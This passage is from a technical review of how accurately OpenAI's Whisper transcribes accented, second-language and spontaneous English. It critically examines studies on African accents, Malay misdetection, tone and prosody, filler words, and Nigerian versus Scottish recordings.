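| Nigeria | 26.5% |
| Ghana | 27.2% |

On audiobooks, the same model had a WER of 2.0%. Much of the difference has little to do with accent, because clinical notes and noisy parliamentary debates are hard to transcribe in any accent. On recordings of people reading African names, large-v3 had a WER of 73.1%, though some of those errors are probably only differences in spelling, as with the names in Common Voice.

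The differences between countries are weak evidence about accent, because the kinds of recordings also differed by country. The parliamentary debates come only from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. GPT-4o Transcribe, one of OpenAI's paid models, had a WER of 64% on the debates. Its overall rates for those four countries ranged from 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% for Rwanda and Uganda. That gap partly reflects the type of recording, so it doesn't measure how much harder one accent is than another. Large-v3 had a much lower WER on the debates (20.0%), but its country figures also combine different kinds of recordings.

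They also don't separate speakers by first language. A Nigerian average combines speakers of Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller languages, as well as some people who grew up speaking English.

The best system in the comparison was Sahara, made by Intron Health, the company that employs Ashungafac and colleagues. They report an average WER of 15.1% across countries for its first version and 13.9% for its second, against 21.2% for Whisper large-v3. Five of the second version's seven country results are identical, in the same order, to its results for five of the source collections, which looks like a copying mistake. The first version's results don't have this problem. Intron Health had an advantage in testing its own product on data it collected, but the first version's six-point lead suggests that the accents themselves don't prevent a recogniser from doing better than Whisper.

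### When Whisper mistakes English for Malay

When Whisper has to detect the language itself, it can also mistake the English of speakers in South-East Asia for Malay. It then writes the transcript in Malay, however clearly the person spoke.

Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, measured how often this happens with Whisper small.

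| English accent | Recordings | Whisper small detected English |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistani | 189 | 96% |
| American | 204 | 96% |
| Hindi | 190 | 93% |
| Singaporean | 205 | 81% |
| Malaysian | 215 | 63% |

Whisper misidentified the language in 79 of the 215 Malaysian recordings. This is worse than mishearing a word because it can make the whole transcript meaningless. In a small trial, participants in Singapore played hotel guests making requests to the front desk. Whisper transcribed one participant's English as a meaningless string of Malay or Indonesian that repeated the word for "a person".

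Larger models identify the language more accurately but still make mistakes. In a test that mixed English with Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi, large-v3 identified the language correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for the small model. When Feng and colleagues replaced Whisper's language detector with their own, which was right 98% of the time with large-v3, the WER fell from 40.4% to 28.6%, so better language detection fixed only part of the problem. These rates cover all five languages, and the researchers had added noise to the recordings and altered their pitch, so the rates don't measure Whisper's ordinary accuracy on Malaysian English.

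Someone who plans to speak only English can avoid the failure by setting the language manually. If researchers do this in a test, the failure won't occur, and they will measure a lower error rate than a Malaysian user gets with the default settings.

South-East Asian accents can make Whisper much less accurate even when the speech is certain to be English. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) tested a version of large-v3 that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on aviation radio. Its word error rate (WER) was 38% on less accented air traffic recordings, 46% on German, Swiss and French speakers, and 55% on South-East Asian speakers. A Whisper small model fine-tuned on South-East Asian recordings had a WER of 9.8% on that accent, despite having about a sixth as many parameters.

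The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because its training could have covered the local call signs and radio conditions as well as the accent, while the large model's 38% was measured on the collection used for its own fine-tuning. But an error rate of 55% from a model already trained on aviation phrases is a reason not to assume that Whisper's robustness extends to every accent and setting.

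### Does Whisper fail where people fail?

Human listeners find some speakers harder to understand than others, so it would be less surprising, though still a problem, if a recogniser made the same mistakes as people. Researchers who study second-language speech distinguish between accentedness, comprehensibility and intelligibility. Accentedness is how different someone sounds from the local community. Comprehensibility is how easy a listener finds the person to understand. Intelligibility is how much the listener actually understands, and it can be perfect even when the accent is strong. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to write down what they hear.

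WER is closest to intelligibility, since both are measured from transcripts. For human listeners, intelligibility depends on proficiency. *The relationship between intelligibility and comprehensibility in second language speech* used the six levels of the Common European Framework, which run from A1 for beginners to C2. Speakers at B2 and above were intelligible and comprehensible, meaning easy to understand. Those at A2 and B1 were more intelligible than comprehensible, so listeners could understand them, but with effort. Only the A1 speakers were low on both.

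Whisper doesn't always do badly on beginners. Researchers tested six recognisers on 190 recordings of Korean elementary school pupils reading English aloud, and Whisper large-v3 had a WER close to zero. Human raters heard clear differences in how accented the children were and how easy they were to understand, but large-v3's error rates correlated only weakly with those ratings. The error rates of Whisper base, a much weaker model, correlated better because it made more errors on the children whom people also found hard to understand.

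This accuracy helps a child who wants to dictate a message, but it makes Whisper less useful to a teacher who wants to mark pronunciation, because if nearly every transcript is perfect, there is little variation to compare with the ratings. A perfect transcript also doesn't prove that the child pronounced every word well, since the decoder can supply a likely word from a poor pronunciation. Work with French learners of English, who often drop the *h* at the start of words, supports this. The medium model tended to write what a native listener would have understood, while the tiny model's odd transcripts were often plausible records of the learner's mistakes.

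Chen, Kwong and Creel (2024), in *Accented sentence and word recognition*, tested this use of context directly. They had ten American and ten Mexican Spanish-accented speakers record 300 sentences, and compared Whisper with 75 human transcribers on the last word of each. Some sentences had predictable endings, such as a farmer milking cows, and others had implausible ones, such as a farmer milking a nose. They also cut out the last words and presented them alone.

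Whisper made more errors on the Spanish-accented speakers than on the Americans, though larger models made fewer errors overall. Both Whisper and the human transcribers did better when the last word of a sentence was predictable. The rest of the sentence helped people only when it made the last word likely, but it helped Whisper somewhat even when the sentence was nonsensical. On isolated words, people were more accurate than Whisper. Chen and colleagues suggest that Whisper may have had few single words in its training data, or that it may need to hear more of a speaker than a person does before it can make sense of the sounds. This weakness would matter to someone with an accent who gives one-word answers to an automated phone line, and tests with full sentences don't measure it.

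*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, by Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, compared four recognisers with human listeners on noisy recordings of second-language speakers. Only Whisper matched or beat the listeners' accuracy, but its transcripts were often quite different from theirs, especially when the noise was loud.

AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reports a comparison between Whisper and native British listeners, although it tested noise and face masks rather than foreign accents. People who missed part of a sentence were more likely to write down a fragment, while Whisper was more likely to complete the sentence with wrong information.

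Issa and colleagues (2026) also found similar overall error rates for Whisper and human listeners outside English. On non-native speakers of Arabic, large-v3 had a WER of 66%, against an average of 67% for ten human listeners. Whisper tended to make fewer errors on speakers whom people rated as more intelligible, and more on those with stronger accents. Error rates this high made such a relationship easier to detect than among the Korean pupils. The result can't be applied to English, for which Whisper had far more training data, and it doesn't show that Whisper and the listeners got the same words wrong.

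The kind of mistake in a transcript can matter more to the reader than the number of mistakes. If a Vietnamese speaker names a medicine and Whisper writes the name of a different one in a fluent sentence, the reader has no reason to question it. A human transcriber who missed the name might leave a gap, and the reader would know to ask about it.

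## First-language prosody as an explanation

An accent includes prosody (the rhythm, stress, pitch and timing of speech) as well as vowels and consonants. Speakers bring prosodic habits from their first language into English, and some researchers think these habits explain why speakers of tonal languages such as Vietnamese tend to get worse transcripts. The pattern has appeared in more than one recogniser, but its cause is hard to identify because tonal languages often differ from English in other ways.

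### Tone, pitch accent and stress

In a tonal language, pitch is part of the word. The Mandarin syllable *ma* means "mother" with a high, level pitch and "horse" with a dipping one. *Tone in Perspective* (Liang and Levow, 2025) reports that Mandarin has four tones plus a neutral one, Thai has five and Vietnamese six, and that over half the world's languages are tonal.

Japanese is a pitch-accent language. In the Tokyo dialect, a word has at most one point where the pitch drops, and its position can change the meaning. *Hashi* means "chopsticks" if the pitch falls after the first syllable and "bridge" if it starts low and rises.

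In stress-accent languages, such as English, Spanish and Russian, one syllable of a word is more prominent than the others. In Spanish, for example, stress distinguishes *término* ("term") from *terminó* ("he or she finished").

Linguists also use "pitch accent" for the change in pitch English speakers make on a word they want to highlight, as in "the RED one, not the blue one". *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (2024) explains that this kind of accent is a property of the phrase, whereas tone and stress are properties of the word. From here on, "pitch accent" means the Japanese kind.

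### How these habits carry into English

English speakers mark a stressed syllable by making it longer and louder, changing its pitch, and giving it a full vowel. Vowels in unstressed syllables weaken towards the "uh" at the start of "about". In *Identification of Non-Native English Speakers' L1s via Patterns of Prosodic Feature Deviance*, Talley (2023) points out that a speaker's first language may already use some of these cues for another purpose. Vietnamese speakers use pitch to distinguish words, so pitch may be less available to them for marking stress. Finnish speakers distinguish words by the length of their sounds, so they may be reluctant to lengthen a vowel for emphasis.

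In the sentence "The doctor can see you at ten", most Americans reduce "can" to something like "k'n". If a speaker gives it a full vowel, it sounds much like an American "can't", whose final *t* is often barely audible. A recogniser trained mainly on native speech could then transcribe it as "can't", and the decoder would be unlikely to correct the error because both sentences are plausible.

Timing can also cause recognition errors. English speakers hold a vowel longer before *g* than before *k*, and this is one of the main differences between "bag" and "back". If a speaker gives both words the same short vowel, a recogniser may transcribe "bag" as "back".

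The effect of pitch is less direct. Stressing the wrong syllable of "record" doesn't change the transcript, because the noun and the verb are spelled the same. Only a few pairs, such as "insight" and "incite", differ in both stress and spelling. Pitch and stress also help listeners tell where words begin, so unusual patterns could cause errors at word boundaries.

Some of these effects involve vowels as much as prosody. Leaving "can" unreduced is a stress habit, but it also changes the vowel that the recogniser receives. This makes it hard, even in principle, to say how many errors prosody causes.

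Full vowels might even help Whisper recognize function words. *PAREDA* (2026), which presents a collection of research discussions in several accents, attributes the articles and prepositions missing from Whisper tiny's transcripts to accents in which speakers reduce the vowels of these words. If this is right, Whisper should drop fewer of these words when a speaker pronounces their vowels in full. But the evidence comes from sorting the errors by part of speech, which doesn't show how speakers pronounced the vowels. Whisper also added function words slightly more often than it dropped them (44% of function-word errors against 40%), and its error rate was six times as high on technical terms as on function words.

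L2 English carries prosodic traces of the speaker's first language. Talley reduced recordings from the Speech Accent Archive to measurements of loudness, pitch and duration. Using these measurements, simple statistical models distinguished L2 speakers from Americans with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.7% for distinguishing Mandarin speakers from Americans, or one mistake in 79 speakers.

However, duration was more useful than pitch for telling the groups apart, and the models were almost as accurate for speakers of Spanish (95%) and Russian (94%), which have stress rather than tone, so non-American prosody isn't unique to speakers of tonal languages. If it causes those speakers' extra errors, some particular part of it must be responsible.

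### The gap between tonal and stress-accent languages

The best-known figures come from Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*. They tested six versions of Whisper, three models from NVIDIA's Canary family and Microsoft's Phi-4 on seven collections of English speech covering more than 300 varieties. The collections included the Speech Accent Archive, L2-ARCTIC and recordings of learners taking speaking tests.

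Roll and Graham then grouped speakers by the prosodic type of their first language. The mean WER was about 10% for speakers of tonal languages and 5.5% for speakers of stress-accent languages. Native English speakers had a mean WER a little over a third of that for tonal-language speakers. Roll and Graham write that the tonal rate is "more than double" the stress-accent rate, but these figures give a ratio of about 1.8.

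These error rates are for NVIDIA's Canary-1B, not Whisper. Roll and Graham say the pattern held for all three Canary models, but they give no equivalent breakdown for Whisper. A similar pattern in Whisper would not be surprising, because the two models are about equally accurate on L2 speakers in the Speech Accent Archive, with a WER of 4.0% for Canary-1B and 4.2% for Whisper large. But these overall rates don't show whether both models make more errors on the same speakers.

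The chart of these results gives group sizes of 21 for tonal languages, 79 for stress-accent languages, 5 for pitch-accent languages and 5 for native English. Roll and Graham describe these as numbers of speakers, which can't be right. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (DiChristofano, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Speech Accent Archive alone has 2,713 speakers with 212 first languages, and Talley picked 48 Americans from it. The numbers almost certainly count first languages or varieties instead. If so, the tonal average is based on many more than 21 people and is more reliable than Roll and Graham's description suggests. The pitch-accent group is too small to say much about either way.

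The averages may also reflect differences between the collections of recordings. Canary-1B's WER on L2 speakers ranged from 4.0% in the Speech Accent Archive to 16.7% on recordings from an online speaking-practice platform. If speakers of tonal languages were more common in the harder collections, their average WER would be higher even if their accents were no harder to recognise. Roll and Graham don't report the prosodic groups separately for each collection, so this remains possible.

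A study of another system avoids the problem by using only one collection. Chan, Choe and colleagues (2022), in *Training and typological bias in ASR performance for world Englishes*, tested Otter, a commercial transcription service, on 24 varieties of English, 21 of them non-native. Otter did better on the accents it lists as supported than on others, but within each group it did better on speakers whose first language was not tonal. So Otter's list of supported accents doesn't fully explain the tonal gap, though the list doesn't show how much of each accent was in the training data.

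The main evidence for Whisper itself comes from *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, in which Graham and Roll found an association between WER and first-language type. In their summary of the results, they call this association "notable", as they do those with sex and proficiency, but do not give its size. According to *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025), Graham and Roll also linked the errors to the set of vowels in a speaker's first language. This is weak support for a prosodic explanation because it suggests that first language matters to Whisper's accuracy, but not which part of the first language is responsible.

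### Is tone the cause?

In McGuire's test, Whisper did badly only on the Vietnamese speakers. It did about as well on the Mandarin speakers as on the Arabic and Spanish speakers. Vietnamese and Mandarin are both tonal, so if tone were the main problem, Whisper should have done badly on both groups. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect of tone.

Syllable structure is a strong rival explanation. Many English words contain consonant clusters, as in "asked" and "sixth", which many languages don't allow. In *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes*, Choe, Chen and colleagues (2022) examined Otter's mistakes on 1,227 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive. They used a pronunciation dictionary to convert the transcripts into speech sounds, so that writing "asked" for "ask" counted as one wrong sound rather than one wrong word. Otter made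 significantly more cluster errors on speakers whose first language has no clusters.

Choe and colleagues classified each language by whether it allows consonant clusters at the start or end of a syllable. Adding tone to their classification makes the difficulty clear.

| | Tonal | Not tonal |
|---|---|---|
| Allows some clusters | none | English, German, Swiss German, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu, Dari |
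| Allows no clusters | Mandarin, Cantonese, Thai, Vietnamese | Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Arabic, Amharic, Tagalog |

All four tonal languages are in the group without clusters, so when Otter does worse on their speakers, the reason could be tone, missing consonants or both. The best comparison is along the bottom row. If Otter made many more errors on Thai and Vietnamese speakers than on Japanese and Indonesian speakers of similar proficiency, tone would look like a better explanation.

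Single consonants and vowels are also involved. Otter confused words like "bag" and "back" least for speakers whose first languages contrast these consonants as English does. It seemed to confuse them more for Mandarin and Cantonese speakers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.075). Vowel errors occurred mostly where the speaker's first language makes fewer distinctions than English. For example, Vietnamese does not distinguish the vowels of "ship" and "sheep", and Otter transcribed one Vietnamese speaker's "thick slabs" as "techs lab". It also transcribed an Arabic speaker's "Stella" as "stealer".

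*Investigating the Sensitivity of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems to Phonetic Variation* found a similar pattern in another recogniser, where pronunciations that were rare or absent in the training data led to the same kinds of error across speakers.

Final consonants could help explain the result for Vietnamese. Vietnamese has no final *s*, and its final *p*, *t* and *k* end without the small burst of air that makes them easy to hear. Vietnamese speakers of English often drop final consonants, so "nice" can sound like "nigh", and plural and past-tense endings may disappear. But Mandarin allows even fewer final consonants, so if only the number of permitted sounds mattered, Whisper would do worse on Mandarin speakers. How speakers handle a difficult ending may matter more. Someone who adds a short vowel after the *s* of "nice" still pronounces the *s*, so Whisper can use it to recognize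 the word.

Proficiency and exposure to English are harder to dismiss. The stress-accent group in Roll and Graham's study probably includes many speakers of languages like German and Dutch, who often start English early and hear a lot of it. Their languages also share many words with English. Roll and Graham compare the groups' averages without adjusting for proficiency. Choe and colleagues' statistical models don't include it either, although the Speech Accent Archive records when each speaker began learning English. Some of the apparent effect of tone may come from starting English later, for example at 14 instead of 7.

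However, high proficiency might not be enough. Choe and colleagues suggest in their slides on the study that Otter may depend on speakers making a contrast the way native speakers do. A fluent speaker may always distinguish "ship" from "sheep", but mainly by vowel length, whereas Americans rely more on vowel quality. A person would soon get used to this, but a recogniser might not.

Related languages are also not independent cases, because they inherited some of the same features. Roll and Graham describe the tonal disadvantage in terms of three Asian language families, Sino-Tibetan, Austroasiatic and Tai-Kadai. If several of the 21 tonal languages are varieties of Chinese, they share simple syllables and many of the same consonants as well as tones. Counting each one separately makes the evidence about tone look stronger than it is.

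Languages that differ from their relatives in whether they have tones are more informative. Punjabi is tonal, unlike the related Hindi, and Khmer has no tones, though the related Vietnamese does. In a small comparison of this kind, from Javed and colleagues' test of Indian speakers, Whisper's WER was highest for speakers of Bodo, which is tonal, but almost as high for speakers of Assamese and Nepali, which aren't. Something else the three groups share, such as schooling or regional pronunciation, could explain most of Whisper's difficulty with them.

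*A Pilot Study of GSLM-based Simulation of Foreign Accentuation* (2024), which tested Whisper medium on simulated accents, also gives some evidence against tone as the explanation. The researchers passed recordings of American English through speech synthesis models trained on other languages, which gave the output a kind of foreign accent. Whisper transcribed the Spanish and French versions more accurately than the Chinese and Japanese ones. Japanese is not tonal, so distance from English explains the similar results for Japanese and Chinese better than tone does. However, a separate program for transcribing individual sounds detected similar numbers of sound errors in the Japanese, Spanish and French versions. Either some sound errors make words harder to recognize than others do, or Whisper was affected by something that a count of sound errors leaves out, possibly prosody. Synthetic accents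 are only a rough substitute for real ones, though.

### Evidence from rhythm

Tone is a doubtful cause, but rhythm might be a better one. English speakers alternate long and short syllables, while Spanish and Mandarin speakers keep syllable lengths more even. Spanish and Mandarin are alike in this way even though Roll and Graham's comparison treats stress languages and tone languages as different prosodic types. A rhythm effect would also fit the similar error rates for Spanish and Chinese speakers in McGuire's test.

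Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested how rhythm affects the recognition of native speakers. Twenty Black high-school students who spoke African American English and 19 White speakers of General American English read the same paragraph. The researchers cut the recordings into 496 phrases, measured the vowels and consonants, and transcribed the speech with Deepgram, a commercial recogniser. One measure, VarcoV, is the standard deviation of a phrase's vowel durations as a percentage of their mean, so it is zero when all the vowels are equally long.

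The WER was about 8 percentage points higher for the African American English speakers than for the White speakers. Among the African American English speakers, phrases with more variable vowel durations had more errors, and Lai and Holliday conclude that rhythm contributes to the racial gap. But these speakers' vowel durations were less variable on average than the White speakers', which should have reduced their errors if variable timing causes errors. Among the White speakers, phrases with more variable vowel durations had fewer errors.

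Rhythm may well affect individual phrases, but these results don't explain why one group had more errors than the other. The groups also differed in age, and the students were recorded at school while the White speakers were recorded over the internet. The timing differences may come from vowels. Lai and Holliday note that speakers of African American English more often pronounce the vowel of "ride" without its glide, which makes it shorter. The earlier study of Appalachian speakers found no link between errors and either of two rhythm measures.

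*You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) tested timing on Whisper more directly by changing how long a synthetic voice held the vowels in pairs like "ship" and "sheep", in phrases that gave no clue to the right word. Swaps within such a pair made up 71% of Whisper's errors on the target words with the unmodified voice, but less than 37% with every modified version. The overall error rate hardly changed, staying within 3% across all versions. Vowel length clearly influenced which wrong word Whisper wrote, but better timing mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

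### What Whisper retains of stress and pitch

Prosody can cause errors in Whisper's transcripts only if the encoder preserves some information about it. In *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Inclusive Prosodic Stress Analysis*, Sohn, Knutsen and Stromswold (2025) trained large-v2 to mark stress in its transcripts. They used recordings of 66 native English-speaking students, some autistic, saying pairs that differ in stress. For word stress and contrastive stress, the training transcripts put the stressed part in capitals. The table compares a version trained to use this notation on a single student's recordings with one trained on all three kinds of stress, and with trained human listeners.

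| Kind of stress | Example | Trained on one student | Trained on all kinds | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasal | "green house" or "greenhouse" | 70.7% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| Word | "insight" or "incite" | 39.5% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| Contrastive | "RED sheep" or "red SHEEP" | 49.7% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

After a little extra training, Whisper came within about three percentage points of the human listeners on every kind of stress. Its audio input evidently contains enough information to identify stress, but the ordinary version may not use stress to decide between words. The students were also all native speakers, so the result doesn't show whether Whisper would identify a Vietnamese speaker's stress correctly.

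In a follow-up, *Analyzing Whisper's Representation Learning of Prosodic Stress Patterns*, Sohn, Dalawella and colleagues (2026) examined how the fine-tuned models represent these differences. Word stress and contrastive stress shared a prosodic pattern. The models distinguished phrases like "green house" and "greenhouse" mainly by their individual sounds, so even a task designed around stress didn't always depend on prosody.

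Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) studied Whisper's encoder without training it to mark stress. In *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, they trained detectors to recognise when someone has finished speaking. Adding 41 hand-built measures of pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality helped a lot when the detector used only raw audio features, but very little when it used the output of a speech encoder, including Whisper's. The encoder had already captured most of the useful information for that task.

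*WHISTRESS* (2025), which adds a stress detector to Whisper, found that the model's deeper layers carried less information about pitch, loudness and duration than its earlier ones. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports that WhisperPro, a version of large-v3 modified to keep more prosody, retained more information about pitch and loudness than the original. Its WER was also slightly lower, so keeping prosody needn't harm transcription.

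*Non-Native Accents Persist in Speech Model Representations* reports that differences between native and non-native speech persist through all of Whisper's layers, and Whisper tends to make more errors on recordings that are further from native speech. This distance could reflect prosody, vowels and consonants, or hesitant reading.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Separating these causes would require changing a speaker's prosody without changing the vowels and consonants. Liang and Levow did something close to this for pitch. They replaced the changing pitch of each recording with its average, kept the durations, loudness and overall spectrum, and ran the result through XLS-R, a speech model they had fine-tuned separately for each of six languages. The WER rose by 23 percentage points for Thai, 19 for Mandarin and 12 for Vietnamese, which are tonal, but by only 7 or 8 for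 Uzbek, Indonesian and Turkish, which aren't.

They tested people speaking those languages, not L2 English. Still, the small losses for the non-tonal languages suggest that a recogniser can do without most pitch information when pitch doesn't distinguish words. English is non-tonal, which is a reason to doubt that unusual pitch alone makes an English transcript much less accurate.

The same technique could swap prosody between speakers. L2-ARCTIC would be a good starting point because its Vietnamese, Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic speakers read the same sentences, which American speakers have also recorded. Researchers would align each L2 recording with an American one, sound by sound, and make four versions of every sentence.

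| | American pitch, timing and loudness | Vietnamese pitch, timing and loudness |
|---|---|---|
| American vowels and consonants | A | B |
| Vietnamese vowels and consonants | C | D |

All four, including A and D, would have to go through the same audio processing, because the processing itself can cause errors. The researchers would then transcribe them using one Whisper checkpoint with the language set to English. Suppose the WER was 2% for A and 12% for D. If it was 11% for C and 3% for B, prosody would account for about one point of the ten-point difference, and vowels and consonants for the rest. If it was instead 5% for C and 9% for B, prosody would be the larger cause.

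Exchanging pitch and timing separately would show which of them matters. To test tone, the study would also need Japanese or Indonesian speakers, whose languages have simple syllables but no tones, and speakers of tonal languages from other families, such as Yoruba and Punjabi. All groups should be matched for proficiency. Some sentences should include unpredictable words, so that the decoder can't mask a problem by predicting words from context.

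The researchers would have to analyse words with dropped consonants separately, because a missing consonant has no duration to adjust. A full vowel in "can" would stay full even if they shortened it, so they would also need to decide in advance whether to count unreduced vowels as prosody or as pronunciation, or else alter them in a separate version of the recordings.

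## Read, spontaneous and conversational speech

Most of the error rates so far come from people reading aloud, but much of what people want transcribed is unscripted, such as meetings, interviews and voice messages. Unscripted speech is called spontaneous, and spontaneous speech between two or more people is called conversational. *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR* found that Whisper is less accurate on conversation than on read speech, and the Scottish charity calls were far harder for it than studio recordings.

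Some of the extra errors are words that Whisper mishears, and others are hesitations that it leaves out.

### Why unscripted speech is harder

People pronounce most words fairly fully when reading aloud, but in conversation "going to" becomes "gonna" and "did you eat yet?" can shrink to something like "jeet yet?". Short grammatical words often lose the most, and some evidence suggests that recognisers struggle with them in casual talk. Imai, Chowdhury and Stent (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Source ASR Systems*, ran 400 speaking turns from each of six collections through six recognisers, including Whisper's medium English-only model. They scored the transcripts with and without very common words such as "the" and "of". Excluding these words lowered the average WER from 106% to 96% on noisy dinner-table conversations, but raised it from 17% to 21% on company earnings calls. The common words were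 therefore easier than average to recognise on the calls and harder than average at the dinner table, where background noise may have contributed as much as casual pronunciation.

Unscripted speakers also plan their sentences while they talk. They say "um", repeat a word while looking for the next one, or abandon a sentence and start again. Each restart breaks the grammar that a recogniser uses to predict the next word.

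People also talk over each other in conversation. Whisper writes a single stream of text without speaker labels, so it has to leave out one of the overlapping speakers or mix their words together. Background voices are a related problem. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) tested 40 recognisers, including Whisper, on four private test sets, three of them made from publicly available online videos. The ten best systems had WERs of 2.6% to 4.0% on speech with background music, but 12.5% to 19.5% on speech with noise such as traffic and crowd chatter. The researchers attribute this to chatter containing speech, which makes it hard to filter out.

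Imai and colleagues' test was too weak to show that Whisper handles overlapping speech well. They found no significant effect of overlap and took this as a sign of robustness, but Whisper's error rate varied so much from turn to turn that even an estimated difference of 33 percentage points was not statistically significant.

Friends also laugh and get excited when they talk. The ten best systems in Ayllon and colleagues' test all had error rates 3 to 5 percentage points higher on excited, happy speech than on angry or frightened speech.

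The wording of conversation can also make it harder to recognise. A friend would understand "Did you get the thing from what's-his-name?", but the sentence gives a recogniser little help in predicting the next word. Ayllon and colleagues found that systems with a built-in language model did especially well on conversation, probably because they modelled informal phrasing better. Whisper's decoder does a similar job, but it was trained only on transcripts.

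The combined effect of these difficulties varies by setting. The average WER across Imai and colleagues' six recognisers was 17% on earnings calls, 55% in meetings and 106% at the dinner table. Three of the six were trained to transcribe using audiobooks, which raises the averages, but even the best system's error rates were 2%, 16% and 39%.

### When a good transcript counts as wrong

Suppose someone says "she wants, uh, she wanted to, to rent the, um, flat", and Whisper outputs "She wanted to rent the flag." It gets one word wrong and leaves out the false start, the repeated "to" and the fillers. Another recogniser transcribes every word correctly, including the hesitations. The table gives the scores for both transcripts against three versions of the reference. For the second and third versions, "uh" and "um" are also deleted from the transcripts, as OpenAI's normaliser would do.

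| Reference | Words | Tidied transcript with "flag" | Full transcript with "flat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the speaker said | 11 | 6 errors, 54.5% | 0 errors, 0% |
| The same without "uh" and "um" | 9 | 4 errors, 44.4% | 0 errors, 0% |
| "she wanted to rent the flat" | 6 | 1 error, 16.7% | 3 errors, 50% |

The tidied transcript's WER ranges from 16.7% to 54.5% depending on the reference, although Whisper misheard only one word. Deleting the fillers from the reference helps only partly, because the false start ("she wants") and the repeated "to" remain. Using the cleaned reference creates the opposite bias. Words that the speaker really said count as errors for the second recogniser, which therefore ranks below Whisper, even though Whisper misheard "flat" as "flag".

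The better reference depends on the use. Someone reading meeting minutes wants the tidy version, while a language teacher assessing fluency needs the hesitations.

Whisper leaves out nearly all fillers. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested it on recordings of people practising conversational English on a language-learning app, with about 2,000 recordings from each of three regions.

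| Speakers from | WER, Whisper | Fillers that Whisper kept |
|---|---|---|
| India | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Indonesia | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Latin America | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Husain and colleagues scored these transcripts against references that included fillers such as "um" and "uh", and they cite an estimate that fillers make up 5% to 10% of spontaneous speech. If fillers made up 5% of the speech in the Indian recordings, about half of Whisper's errors on them were omitted fillers. A much larger model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, kept 91% of the fillers and had a WER of 7.1% on the same speakers. The fillers alone could explain its lead of 2.5 percentage points over Whisper.

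Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the reference transcripts, and a person checked only 250 per region. Husain and colleagues preferred Gemini because professional annotators often got local names wrong.

Scoring Whisper against a verbatim reference, which includes fillers such as "um" and "uh", can create an accent gap where none exists. Husain and colleagues cite research in which people learning English used fillers more than twice as often as native speakers. If an American uses four fillers in every 100 words and a learner uses nine, and Whisper drops the fillers but transcribes everything else perfectly, the WER is 4% for the American and 9% for the learner.

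Normalisation would remove this gap, but not one caused by repetitions and restarts.

McGuire tested five recognisers on read sentences from L2 speakers and on stories that 22 of those speakers told in their own words. Whisper had the lowest error rate on the sentences, but Rev AI did best on the stories, with a mean match error rate (MER) of 6.3%. The recognisers also differed a good deal in how they handled fillers, repetitions and corrections, so their ranking on spontaneous speech partly reflects how much each one edits these out.

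Whisper's 6.3% error rate on the stories is not much higher than its 5.4% on the read sentences. One person telling a story into a good microphone is still fairly easy to transcribe, even when they are speaking a second language.

### Nigerian and Scottish recordings

In *Transcribing Diverse Voices* (2025), Weilinghoff tested Whisper on a much wider range of situations, using recordings from the Nigerian and Scottish parts of the International Corpus of English, which collects comparable samples of English from around the world. The 120 files, 60 from each country, totalled about 25 hours and covered 12 categories, including broadcast discussions, school lessons, parliamentary debates and cross-examinations. Weilinghoff compared Whisper's output with the corpus's manual transcripts.

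| Model | Nigerian English, mean WER | Scottish English, mean WER | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 54% | 32% | 22 points |
| base | 45% | 29% | 16 points |
| small | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
| medium | 33% | 26% | 7 points |
| large-v2 | 30% | 26% | 4 points |
| large-v3 | 29% | 26% | 3 points |

WER varied widely between files, from nearly zero to above 100%. With large-v3, the standard deviation was 24 percentage points for the Nigerian files and 26 for the Scottish ones, while the two averages differed by only 3 points. With so much variation and only 60 files per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 12 points in favour of the Scottish speakers to 6 points in favour of the Nigerian speakers.

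Weilinghoff then fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Files with several speakers had a WER "roughly 28% higher" than files with one, and good recordings had a WER 25% lower than bad ones. These figures appear to be percentage points, because Weilinghoff also describes the base model's WER as roughly 9% lower than tiny's. For the Nigerian files, WER fell from 54% with tiny to 45% with base, which is a drop of 9 points but a relative fall of 17%.

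On this reading, having several speakers in a recording added 28 points, about nine times the gap between the two varieties with large-v3. The 25 points for recording quality apply only to the tiny model on Nigerian recordings, because Weilinghoff allowed the effect of quality to vary with the Whisper model and the variety.

The difference between Nigerian and Scottish English was not statistically significant in the fitted model (p = 0.28), but that test covers only Whisper's tiny model on poor recordings, because the fitted model also let the difference vary with model size and recording quality. The result can't establish that large-v3 works equally well for the two groups.

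After the adjustments, news broadcasts had a WER 38 points higher than broadcast discussions, which suggests that scripted speech is not always easier to transcribe. Whisper would be expected to transcribe even a single newsreader less accurately than a discussion among several people of the same gender. News has more names, but names alone can hardly explain such a large difference.

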